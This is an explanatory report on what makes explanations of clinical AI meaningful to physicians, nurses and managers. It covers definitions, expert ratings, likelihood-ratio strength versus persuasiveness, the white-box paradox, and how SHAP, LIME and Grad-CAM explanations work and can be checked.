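# Meaningful explanations of clinical AI: what physicians, nurses and managers can judge with limited time and expertise

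## What makes an explanation of a clinical AI meaningful?

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that takes in data about a patient and returns a prediction, a reading of an image or advice on treatment. Many systems also give a reason, such as the measurements that raised a risk score, a coloured patch over part of an X-ray or a paragraph of medical argument. The usual argument for giving reasons is that hospital staff have to catch the software's mistakes, which is hard to do from a number alone, but it is less clear that the reasons help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people defer to machine reasoning, interprets the clinical experiments as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

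Most of the systems in hospital interview studies predict a risk. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 such studies and found software that forecasts sepsis, delirium, malnutrition, complications after surgery and death in a children's intensive care unit. Image reading is further along commercially. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that most of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration belong to radiology. Other systems advise on treatment, such as which antibiotic to give a critically ill patient. Large language models can write out a diagnosis and the reasons for it. Xu and colleagues, cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, tested such explanations on lay people and primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions.

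Physicians, nurses and managers all have to judge the AI's output. The physician decides on diagnosis and treatment. The nurse watches the patient and decides when to call for help. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a study of AI triage, notes that the triage nurse in an emergency department remains responsible for judging urgency and may have to justify accepting or overriding the software. The manager buys the system, sets the rules for its use and answers for how it performs.

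### An invented ward alarm

In this invented example, a hospital runs an alarm on its general wards that reads each patient's vital signs and warns staff when it predicts that the patient will deteriorate. It raises 100 alerts, 30 for patients who are getting worse and 70 for patients who are not. The screen shows a risk score next to each alert, along with the three measurements that raised the score most.

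The nurse sees the alert first. She has minutes to decide, while other patients wait, whether to leave what she is doing, go to the bedside, repeat the measurements and call the physician. The physician who takes the call decides whether to order tests, start treatment, move the patient to intensive care, or do nothing for now. For that he needs to know whether the patient is deteriorating and from what. The manager, who never sees the patient, decides whether to keep paying for the alarm, how high the risk score must be before it sounds, and how many staff are needed to answer it. The figure of 30 in 100 matters a great deal to her. So does the number of patients who deteriorated without setting off the alarm, which no study of the 100 alerts can supply.

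Suppose the nurse reads the reasons on the screen and calls the physician for 80 of the 100 alerts, 24 of the 30 real ones and 56 of the 70 false ones. The reasons haven't helped her tell real alerts from false ones, because she called for four-fifths of each. Only 30% of her calls are for patients in trouble, the same share she would expect from picking alerts at random. With better reasons, she might call for the same 24 real alerts but only 14 of the false ones. Then 63% of her 38 calls would be for patients who need a physician, and she would miss no more patients than before. The better reasons would have improved her discrimination, which means accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones.

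A real tool similar to this alarm gives up to eight hours' warning of deterioration in intensive care patients and lists three main factors behind each prediction. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about it. The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want from an explanation, but they don't show whether one would expose a false alarm, because the prediction was correct in both scenarios the interviewers showed.

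### A working definition

In this report, an explanation is meaningful if a given user, in the time and with the knowledge available, can use it to tell warranted outputs (the ones that deserve acceptance) from unwarranted ones. This definition is chosen to fit the nurse's problem with her 100 alerts, since "meaningful human explanation" is not an established technical term. European data protection law uses a similar phrase, "meaningful information", for something owed to the people whose data a system processes. "Explainability" has no agreed sense either. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a systematic review of 85 papers on explainability that found no agreement on what an explanation is or what properties it has.

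The definition refers to a given user because users differ, even within one profession. A senior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that junior staff who are still learning need explanations more than senior staff do. In the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, some clinicians wanted only the reasons for a particular output, while others wanted to understand the whole model. In one study of a deterioration tool, those who wanted to understand the whole model tended to already know more about predictive modelling.

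Whether an explanation is meaningful also depends on the decision. One nurse interviewed by Rahman and colleagues saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from chronic lung disease. The time available matters just as much. Clinicians in the children's intensive care unit said they had no time for long interaction with the tool, and one objected to the "mental gymnastics" it would require at three in the morning. A physician who could use an explanation well in ten minutes at a desk may find it worthless with only one minute at a bedside.

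Users also need some knowledge, but not necessarily of software. A common explanation method, SHAP, gives each input a number for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. A participant in a Swiss study who was shown such numbers answered, "I am not a mathematician". Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe an algorithm that distinguished moles from melanoma very well when the photographs were good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the result for a blurred picture, and understanding the algorithm's mathematics would not change that decision. Telling the doctor that the algorithm needs good photographs is therefore a meaningful explanation by the working definition. Whether the user can check the result in other ways also matters. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* notes that confirmatory tests are often hard to get in poorer countries, so users there depend more on the explanation.

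This definition is narrow. Checking the output was a major reason for wanting explanations in nine of the 16 studies in Van Dort and colleagues' review, but participants in eight wanted information they could act on, such as next steps or which risk factors a treatment could change, and in three they wanted help in talking to patients. An explanation can meet those other needs and still not be meaningful under this definition. Finding out whether an explanation is meaningful also takes an experiment, because the answer depends on what users do with right and wrong outputs, which nobody can tell just by reading the explanation.

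### One patient or all patients

A local explanation covers one output for one patient, such as the three factors that the nurse and the physician see beside an alert. The manager needs a global explanation, which covers how the system works and performs over all cases. Both kinds can concern the same data. For example, *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) separates a laboratory test's contribution to one patient's result from its importance to the model overall.

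A well-known pneumonia model, which Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues take from Caruana and colleagues, shows why a clinician may need a global explanation as well as a local one. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the hospitals that supplied the data, patients with lung disease more often went straight to intensive care and received aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. Hospitals that followed the model's scores when deciding whom to admit would have denied beds to some of the most vulnerable patients. A local explanation could have shown a physician that asthma had lowered the score. But the physician also needed to know how the training data came about to understand why, and to recognize that the score was not valid for a patient who had not yet been treated. Health professionals seldom ask where the data came from. Of the 16 articles on explainability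 in the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, 14 stressed explanations that come with or after the output, and three dealt with how the data were prepared.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A physician who sent an asthmatic patient home because of that low score would be showing overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. Underreliance means rejecting a right one. In a Danish study of software that predicts dangerous heart rhythms, a participant described an alarm with so many false positives that the staff chose not to use it, so they also missed any correct warnings it would have given. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, leads to overreliance. One hospital clinician, interviewed about a sepsis warning system, feared that many people would let the tool tell them what to do and "stop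 assessing", and added, "I've seen it happen". Both remarks come from interviews reported by Van Dort and colleagues, so they show that staff have met these problems but not how often.

On the invented ward, a nurse who escalates all 100 alerts overrelies 70 times, and one who ignores them all underrelies 30 times. Telling nurses to trust the alarm more, or less, reduces one error but increases the other. Nurses can reduce both only by getting better at telling correct alerts from false ones.

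### What NIST means by "meaningful"

The best-known official use of the word sets a lower bar. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Their four principles are:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
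- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The NIST report already provides much of the working definition. Phillips and colleagues write that what counts as meaningful depends on the audience, the purpose of the explanation and a person's experience, and changes as the person gains more experience. They also allow for urgency, since a tornado warning explains very little but its brevity suits people who must act at once. An explanation must still be understood by its audience to be meaningful. The first two principles do not require it to be true to the system's process. The third principle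 adds that requirement, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from whether the system's decision was correct.

An explanation can therefore satisfy the first three principles without helping the nurse judge whether an alert is right. Suppose the main factor shown beside an alert is the patient's length of stay. She understands it, and it did raise the score. But it would appear with both true and false alerts for long-stay patients, and it gives her nothing to check. A senior nurse interviewed by Rahman and colleagues complained similarly that everyone knows a longer stay brings more risk. "Breathing rate 28" is no easier to understand and no more accurate, but the nurse can check it by counting the patient's breaths. The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, is more relevant to her problem, since a system that gives no output in cases it can't handle reliably spares her some wrong outputs.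 But it leaves the judgement to the software, and in 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on how to evaluate this principle.

Their survey of ways to measure meaningfulness is closer to the working definition than the principle itself is. One method is to ask people to predict the system's output, which tests understanding. Another is to give people a task along with the system's output and record how long they take and how often they are right. A later framework for medical imaging, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), adds that an explanation can be interpretable but clinically irrelevant if it highlights the wrong areas or does not help with the task. It suggests having users do the task with and without the explanation.

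### What experts want from an explanation

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, asked a panel what makes a good explanation in health AI. They used a Delphi study, in which researchers question experts in rounds and revise the questionnaire in between. They drew 21 candidate attributes from 61 papers and invited 135 people to take part. Of the 39 who did, 25 joined the first round and 32 the second, including 18 who joined both. Most were clinicians or AI developers, in nearly equal numbers, and the rest came from fields such as psychology, philosophy and law. Participants rated each attribute from 1 to 7. Seventeen attributes passed the first round by receiving a 5 or higher from more than 70% of raters, and the panel proposed one more. In the second round, the researchers classed an attribute as "important and critical" if at least 80% gave it a 5 or higher, and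 as "desirable but not essential" if 60% to 80% did.

| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 | What it asks of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Important and critical** | | |
| Purpose aware | 97% | Fits the purpose for which someone wants it |
| Comprehensible | 94% | Is clear to the user |
| Informative | 94% | Closes the gap in the user's knowledge |
| User aware | 91% | Fits the user's needs and abilities |
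| Domain aware | 91% | Uses the terms of the field |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% | Tells how certain the prediction is |
| Context aware | 88% | Bears on the decision at hand |
| Faithful | 84% | Matches how the system turns inputs into outputs |
| Objective | 81% | Leaves little room for subjective reading |
| **Desirable but not essential** | | |
| Selected | at least 75% | Gives specific causes, not the complete cause |
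| Robust | 75% | Withstands small changes of input that leave the output as it was |
| Interactive | 75% | Works as a conversation and adapts to the user |
| Causal | 72% | Gives relevant causes |
| Transparent | 72% | Shows the system's logic, and possibly that it is wrong |
| Contrastive | 72% | Answers "why this and not that?" |
| Evaluative | 66% | Gives evidence for or against the user's own judgement |
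| Time aware | 66% | Fits the time the user has |
| Counterfactual | 66% | Answers "what would happen if?" |

The panel agreed most strongly that an explanation must fit its purpose. In the first round, many members had objected to having a single definition because so much depends on who wants the explanation and why. This supports the relative form of the working definition, but the rest of the ranking fits it less well. "Transparent", the only attribute that mentions finding out that the system is wrong, falls in the lower class, as do "evaluative" and "time aware". Kyrimi and colleagues explain that the importance of time awareness depends on the context and the user, and that it may be critical in some settings. These surely include a hospital ward at night. One panel member disagreed with the whole approach and wanted the definition to focus more on how the AI reached its prediction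 and less on what the user might do with it.

The percentages come from only 32 raters, so just five votes separate the lowest figure in the table, 66% (21 people), from the threshold of the upper class, 81% (26 people). None of the ratings can count as a hospital manager's view, because the study invited 17 people from a group that covered regulators, administrators and policymakers, and none replied. The ratings also record only what experts think a good explanation looks like. Kyrimi and colleagues showed the panel two explanations for each of two medical cases, and 88% preferred the more comprehensible and informative one in one case and 72% in the other. They did not test whether the preferred explanation would have helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

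## What separates a strong explanation from a convincing one?

The experts on Kyrimi and colleagues' panel could choose the explanation they preferred without knowing whether it would expose a wrong prediction. This is possible because an explanation's strength is separate from its convincing power. Its strength is how much the explanation, read correctly, supports the conclusion that the output is right. Its convincing power is how much it changes the reader's belief in that conclusion, whether or not it should. Both have exact definitions and are easier to compare on the same scale.

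### Strength as a likelihood ratio

An explanation can be evidence about an output in the same way that a fever is evidence about influenza. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a doctor who concludes that a patient is twice as likely to have a fever with flu as without it. That "twice" is a likelihood ratio. For an explanation, the hypothesis is that the output is right, so the ratio is:

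strength = P(this explanation | output right) ÷ P(this explanation | output wrong)

The upright bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 supports the output, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds that the output is right by the ratio:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength

Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence, a measure that I. J. Good popularised. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) reports Good's derivation that, up to a constant, it is the only measure that meets three conditions. It must depend only on the two probabilities in the ratio, it must determine the new belief when combined with the old one, and it must add up as evidence accumulates. Both papers use the measure to build explanations by weighing evidence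 for or against a prediction. The same arithmetic works for judging an existing explanation.

On the invented ward, 30 of the 100 alerts are real. Suppose the screen shows a fresh abnormality that the nurse can check at the bedside, such as a breathing rate that has just jumped to 28, with 24 of the 30 real alerts and 14 of the 70 false ones. That is 80% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones, so the explanation's strength is 4. It raises the odds that an alert is real from 30:70 to 120:70, or a 63% chance. Counting gives the same answer, since 24 of the 38 alerts with this explanation are real.

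| What the screen shows | With real alerts | With false alerts | Strength | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh, checkable abnormality | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 4 | 63% |
| No such abnormality | 6 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 0.25 | 10% |
| A fluent general paragraph | 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 1 | 30% |

The second row matters as much as the first, because the nurse has good reason to doubt an alarm that lists no fresh abnormality. The fluent paragraph in the third row, from a different version of the screen, appears with 90% of each kind of alert, so it should leave her belief at 30%.

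Nobody can tell how strong an explanation is just by reading it. Someone has to count how often it appears across many alerts already known to be real or false. "Breathing rate 28" has a ratio of 4 only because it seldom appears with false alerts. If a faulty sensor produced it with 56 of the 70 false alerts, the ratio would fall to 1. The chance that an alert is real also depends on how common real alerts are on the ward. Where only 5 alerts in 100 are real, an explanation with a strength of 4 raises that chance from 5% to just 17%.

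Strength also depends on what the reader already knows. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because such a reasoner has already made full use of that information. Nurses are not ideal reasoners and have rarely read the whole chart, so an explanation may still help them. But a nurse who has just counted the patient's breaths learns nothing from "breathing rate 28", so its strength for her is 1.

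### Convincing power on the same scale

Dividing the user's odds after reading an explanation by the odds before gives its convincing power, which can be compared with its strength. A nurse who moves from 30% to 63% on seeing the fresh abnormality has multiplied her odds by 4, which matches the strength of that explanation. If the fluent paragraph moves her from 30% to 60%, she has multiplied her odds by 3.5, although the paragraph gives no evidence for the alert. A strong explanation can also fail to convince, as when a nurse worn down by false alarms sees the fresh abnormality and stays at 30%.

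Beliefs are hard to observe, so experiments more often record what people do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that readers can use to work out both properties. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, the physician saw the answer given by CORA, a system in which a language model answers from guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

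Three physicians rated CORA's citations on each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. This means that apparent support accompanied about 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, so it counts in an answer's favour by a factor of about 1.9. A lack of support was more informative, since it accompanied 15% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones and so counts against an answer by a factor of 3.6.

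The physicians responded to apparent support both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one in 77% of cases when they saw support and in 34% when they saw none. When CORA was wrong, those who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support and in 2 of 25 when they saw none. This second comparison includes only 48 decisions. Support was also not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support in the citations.

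### Faithful, plausible and strong

Discussions of explanation quality usually focus on two other properties, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard wording from Jacovi and Goldberg, "the accurate representation of the causal chain of decision-making processes in a model". Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to the person who reads it. Neither definition includes whether the output is right, so strength is a third property. There are clinical examples of each of the three occurring without one of the others.

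*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a case in which a model gave plausible reasons that apparently did not all affect its answer. An exam question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart, whose mother had taken lithium and had been dependent on alcohol. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and gave five reasons. Bolla and colleagues then removed the material behind each reason from the question and asked again. Removing the heart defect changed the model's answer, but removing the jaw and palate findings or the mother's substance use did not. A paediatrician would find all five reasons sensible, but by this test the answer depended on only three. Two of those three were the diagnosis itself and its hormonal consequence, which are not findings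 in the baby.

Across six language models and 150 questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test, and the share was lower for right answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). If the test measures faithfulness, answers with faithful explanations were slightly less likely to be right. But the difference may have more ordinary causes. An easy question often contains several findings that each point to the right answer, so removing one doesn't change the answer even if the model used it. A model that answers inconsistently may also switch answers by chance when someone edits the question. Bolla and colleagues found that models scored higher on the test where their answers were less consistent and where the questions were harder, which fits both explanations. They describe the test as a measure of how sensitive the output is, not as proof of what happens inside the model.

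An explanation can also be faithful and plausible but weak. Length of stay, as shown on the ward alarm's screen, is an example because its strength is close to 1.

Conversely, an explanation can be strong without being faithful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) use this point to defend post hoc explanations in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. These explanations come from a second method that approximates the model's behaviour from outside, so critics call them rationalizations. In response, Hatherley and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who saw heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software, were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the software's output. They followed more of its right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. A plausible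 reason is that a radiologist can check the coloured area for a lesion even if the map doesn't accurately reflect the software's reasoning. One study can't show how often this happens, and Hatherley and colleagues call for more research on when such explanations help.

A strong explanation can also be implausible. The ward alarm might list "six sets of observations in four hours" as its main factor. A physician on the telephone may dismiss this because being measured is not a symptom. But nurses measure patients more often when they are worried about them, so the factor could appear much more often with real alerts than with false ones. It would then be good evidence for the physician, but not for the nurse who took the observations, because it would only reflect the nurse's own worry.

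Some faithful explanations are useful because they fail to convince. The best clinical example is the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. "Asthma lowered this score" is a faithful account of what the model did, but a physician who knows that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous will find it absurd. That absurdity warns the physician about the low score, so the explanation's strength is below 1. A more plausible explanation that attributed the low score to good oxygen levels would have hidden the fault. However, faithful explanations do not always reveal such faults. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that explanations may not show when a model relies on a misleading correlation.

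The field's terms have not always distinguished helping users from pleasing them. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) separate fidelity, their word for faithfulness, from "persuasibility". They define persuasibility as usefulness to human users, but then treat it as a measure of satisfaction or comprehension. The fluent paragraph on the ward could therefore score very well on persuasibility.

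### The white box paradox

Explanations are supposed to make a black box, a system whose workings people can't follow, understandable. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) argues that they may only make it seem understandable. It uses the term "white-box paradox" for the possibility that an otherwise good explanation, one that is clear, reassuring and persuasive, misleads the people it is meant to help. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes two forms of the paradox. Users may reject correct advice because the explanation seems faulty, irrelevant or unclear, or they may accept wrong advice because the explanation is persuasive. Later clinical writing, such as *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, is mostly concerned with the second.

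Cabitza and colleagues looked for the effect among 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, who each diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each ECG, they saw a diagnosis that they believed came from an AI, followed by an explanation that a cardiologist had in fact written. The diagnosis shown was right in 70% of the cases, and the explanation was wrong or partly irrelevant in 40%. Participants rated each explanation for comprehensibility, utility and "appropriateness", which covered relevance and correctness.

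Their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and faulty explanations. Higher ratings were correlated with more changes of diagnosis, both from wrong to right (0.52) and from right to wrong (0.39, not statistically significant). The readers may still have noticed some faults, since correct explanations got slightly higher ratings on average and a study with only eight faulty ones could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the study suggests that a cardiologist's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

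One persuasive explanation of a wrong output does not prove that users judge explanations badly. On the invented ward, a nurse who responds to every new abnormality and weighs each one perfectly will still go to 14 patients who are not deteriorating. The paradox points to a real fault only if, over many cases, explanations influence users more than the strength of the explanations warrants.

### Why weak explanations convince

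*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that people are generally more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct.

People overestimate how well they understand complex systems, an error Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AI and warns that an explanation can persuade without adding to understanding. A nurse who reads that heart rate, breathing rate and length of stay raised the score may feel that she now knows how the alarm works. She probably couldn't say what the score would be if the heart rate fell by ten beats, or whether the alarm would have sounded without the length of stay. Her feeling of understanding comes from recognising the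 three terms, which she would recognise just as easily if the alert were false.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that more explanatory material may simply make a system feel more trustworthy. A longer explanation gives readers more to check, which should help those who have time. On a busy ward, where nobody checks every item, a long list mainly makes it seem that the system has considered a lot.

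Fluency probably works in a similar way, because readers notice at once whether a text is clear but have to work to find out whether it is true. In the ECG study, ratings for comprehensibility and appropriateness rose and fell together (correlation 0.86), even though a cardiologist had deliberately made many of the explanations faulty. The readers may have taken clarity as a sign of correctness, or they may have formed one general impression and matched all their ratings to it.

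Agreement with what the reader already believes is harder to guard against because it is part of what makes an explanation plausible. In terms of the odds formula, the reader may count the same belief twice. A physician who suspects sepsis rightly starts with high odds that a sepsis alert is real. If the physician then finds the explanation impressive because it mentions sepsis, they are counting their suspicion again as if it were new evidence. For the same reason, a sound explanation looks weak to someone who had ruled sepsis out.

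Rizzo and colleagues add a mechanism from social psychology. People make sense of each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, and they tend to do the same with software. A sentence such as "the patient's confusion suggests infection" reads as if someone had noticed the confusion and thought about it. Readers then trust it as they would a colleague's report, although the software may have reached its output quite differently.

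Experiments with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about whether the output is right, show that an explanation can gain trust with little content. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar levels of trust with placebo and real explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which citations raised trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random. Both studies measured self-reported trust, which may not match how clinicians act with patients.

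A gain in accuracy does not by itself show that an explanation was strong, because even an uninformative explanation can improve decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words that had influenced a model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting words at random raised it by about 7. Random highlights give no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people read more carefully.

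### Is some persuasion legitimate?

A hospital could reasonably want explanations to be convincing, because correct advice that staff ignore also harms patients. Chanda and colleagues' results support this concern. In 50 cases, CORA was right, the physician was initially wrong and no citation seemed to support CORA. The physician did not switch to the right answer in 33 of them. Over the whole experiment, physicians using CORA changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so the physicians would probably have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

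Some designers openly aim for explanations that convince. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) presents Ardent, a system that learns which kinds of explanation work best for each user. The user makes the final decision, and the explanations are chosen to be as convincing as possible to that user. In simulations and a user study on a difficult image classification task, Ardent did better than competing systems.

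Persuasion helps only to the extent that it favours right outputs, or that the system is already more reliable than its user. Where the system is more reliable, as CORA seems to have been, the hospital can tell physicians how often it is right. That gives them an honest reason to defer without making any particular wrong answer look better than it is. A persuasive explanation makes wrong answers look better, and those are the cases for which the hospital wanted a physician to check. Where the system is often wrong, like the ward alarm, an explanation that persuades nurses whether or not the alarm is right sends them to 70 patients who don't need them. Mueller and colleagues therefore count justified mistrust, as well as justified trust, as a good result of an explanation. Yang and colleagues warn that designers who pursue user satisfaction too far will produce explanations that persuade people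 instead of interpreting the system. A system that adapts to each user's preferences runs this risk unless its designers also check how often it persuades people when it is wrong.

Another problem with the objection is that staff can act on an alert without believing it is probably real. Missing a deteriorating patient is usually much worse than making an unnecessary visit. If a hospital considers it twenty times worse, a nurse should visit the patient after any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being real. That includes the 62 alerts without a fresh abnormality, which have a 10% chance. The hospital can make this a rule and give the reason for it. Nurses can still use the AI's explanations to decide which patient to see first.

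## What does each kind of AI explanation let a user check?

A nurse can use an AI explanation to decide which patient to see first only if it contains something she can check. That depends on how the software produces the explanation. Some kinds point to a measurement she can repeat at the bedside. Others point to part of an image that only a radiologist can read, or give an argument that takes a physician several minutes to follow.

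### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input, such as a blood test or a vital sign, a score for how much it raised or lowered one output. In the invented ward alarm, the three measurements beside the risk score come from a method of this kind. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the change in predicted risk is the winnings. Suppose the alarm's model uses only respiratory rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. It predicts a 10% risk for the average patient. For one patient, it predicts 25% from lactate alone, 20% from respiratory rate alone and 45% from both. Together the two inputs add 35 percentage points, but how much each one adds depends on which is added first. SHAP therefore averages each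 input's contribution over both orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 points (10% to 25%) | 20 points (25% to 45%) |
| Respiratory rate first | 25 points (20% to 45%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| **Average** | **20 points** | **15 points** |

The screen would show 20 points for lactate and 15 for respiratory rate. Separately, lactate adds only 15 points and respiratory rate 10. The model adds the other 10 points of risk for the combination, and SHAP gives half of them to each input. A nurse who sees only "20" and "15" can't tell that the combination mattered.

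Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave one out. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2022) explains that SHAP simulates a missing input by drawing values from a background set of data. The choice of background affects the scores. If the developers compared the same patient with intensive care patients, many of whom have high lactate, the baseline might be 35%, rising to 40% with lactate alone and 43% with respiratory rate alone. The same model would still predict 45% for this patient, but lactate would now get 3.5 points and respiratory rate 6.5, making respiratory rate the main factor instead of lactate.

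LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple equation to the results. The equation's weights serve as the scores. The equation approximates the model only for records similar to this patient's.

Neither method uses any information about what happened to the patient. The SHAP calculation needed only four outputs of the model. Suppose two patients have the same lactate and respiratory rate, but one has sepsis and the other is recovering from a seizure, which can also raise lactate. The model gives both a risk of 45%, and SHAP gives both the same 20 and 15 points. The scores describe the model rather than the disease, so they would still add up if the 45% were badly wrong. They also don't predict the effect of treatment. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that such methods reveal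 causes only if the model is causal.

A nurse can check an input by counting the patient's breaths, and a physician can check one by repeating the lactate test. Cinà and colleagues argue that attributions work better for health records than for images because a glucose level or a body mass index means something by itself. A physician can also notice when the model has given an input the wrong influence, for example by treating a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

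That second check requires the screen to show the factors that actually ranked highest. The system in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet et al., 2025) sorts blackouts into epileptic seizures, fainting and psychogenic seizures. It writes a sentence that names the most likely diagnosis and gives LIME's two highest-ranked inputs as the reasons. If medical experts had not listed an input as relevant to that diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked one that was on the list. The replacement makes the sentence more plausible but less faithful, and it can hide a warning sign such as "asthma lowered this score".

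Readers also fill in what an attribution leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) use the term "leaky explanations" for simplifications that people can read correctly only if they know the details they hide. They interviewed nine lay people about an AI that judged credit applications. The participants mostly read the displayed information correctly, but when they needed information that was missing, they often made plausible assumptions without noticing. For example, some took the shape of a graph of how the prediction changes with one input as a measure of that input's importance. Further explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes.

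### Heat maps on images

Grad-CAM, a method for neural networks, produces many of the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced an output. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many learned patterns is present in each cell. Grad-CAM calculates how much each pattern affects the score for a finding such as pneumonia, weights the patterns accordingly and adds them up cell by cell. In the network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) built for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the grid for a whole chest X-ray has only 10 by 10 cells. Enlarging this grid produces the smooth outlines on the screen.

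SHAP and LIME can also produce heat maps. They divide the image into patches, replace some of them and record how the output changes. Developers also have to choose settings for these methods, such as the patch size or the network layer that Grad-CAM uses. Hicks and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can therefore produce many different maps for one image.

A radiologist can judge whether the coloured area contains a lesion, but most ward nurses cannot. The map doesn't show what the software responded to in that area. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a highlighted kidney, where the reader recognises the kidney but the software may have responded to something else in the same place. Similarly, if the map highlights a collapsed lung, the software might have responded to the chest drain already put in to treat it.

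One way to test whether a heat map is faithful is to replace what the network has learned with random numbers and make the map again, as in the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues. If the map barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found some heat map methods could be insensitive to such changes. Grad-CAM did better when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of two networks. The new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and -0.13). Passing this test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, which may be wrong.

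A deletion test checks whether the coloured areas affect the model's output. The tester covers the patches one by one, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records how quickly the model's confidence drops. *Soft-CAM* (2025) does this with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and treats a sharper drop as a sign of a more faithful map. However, an X-ray with blank squares is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the squares themselves may change its confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that covering areas with a fixed value can distort the results for this reason.

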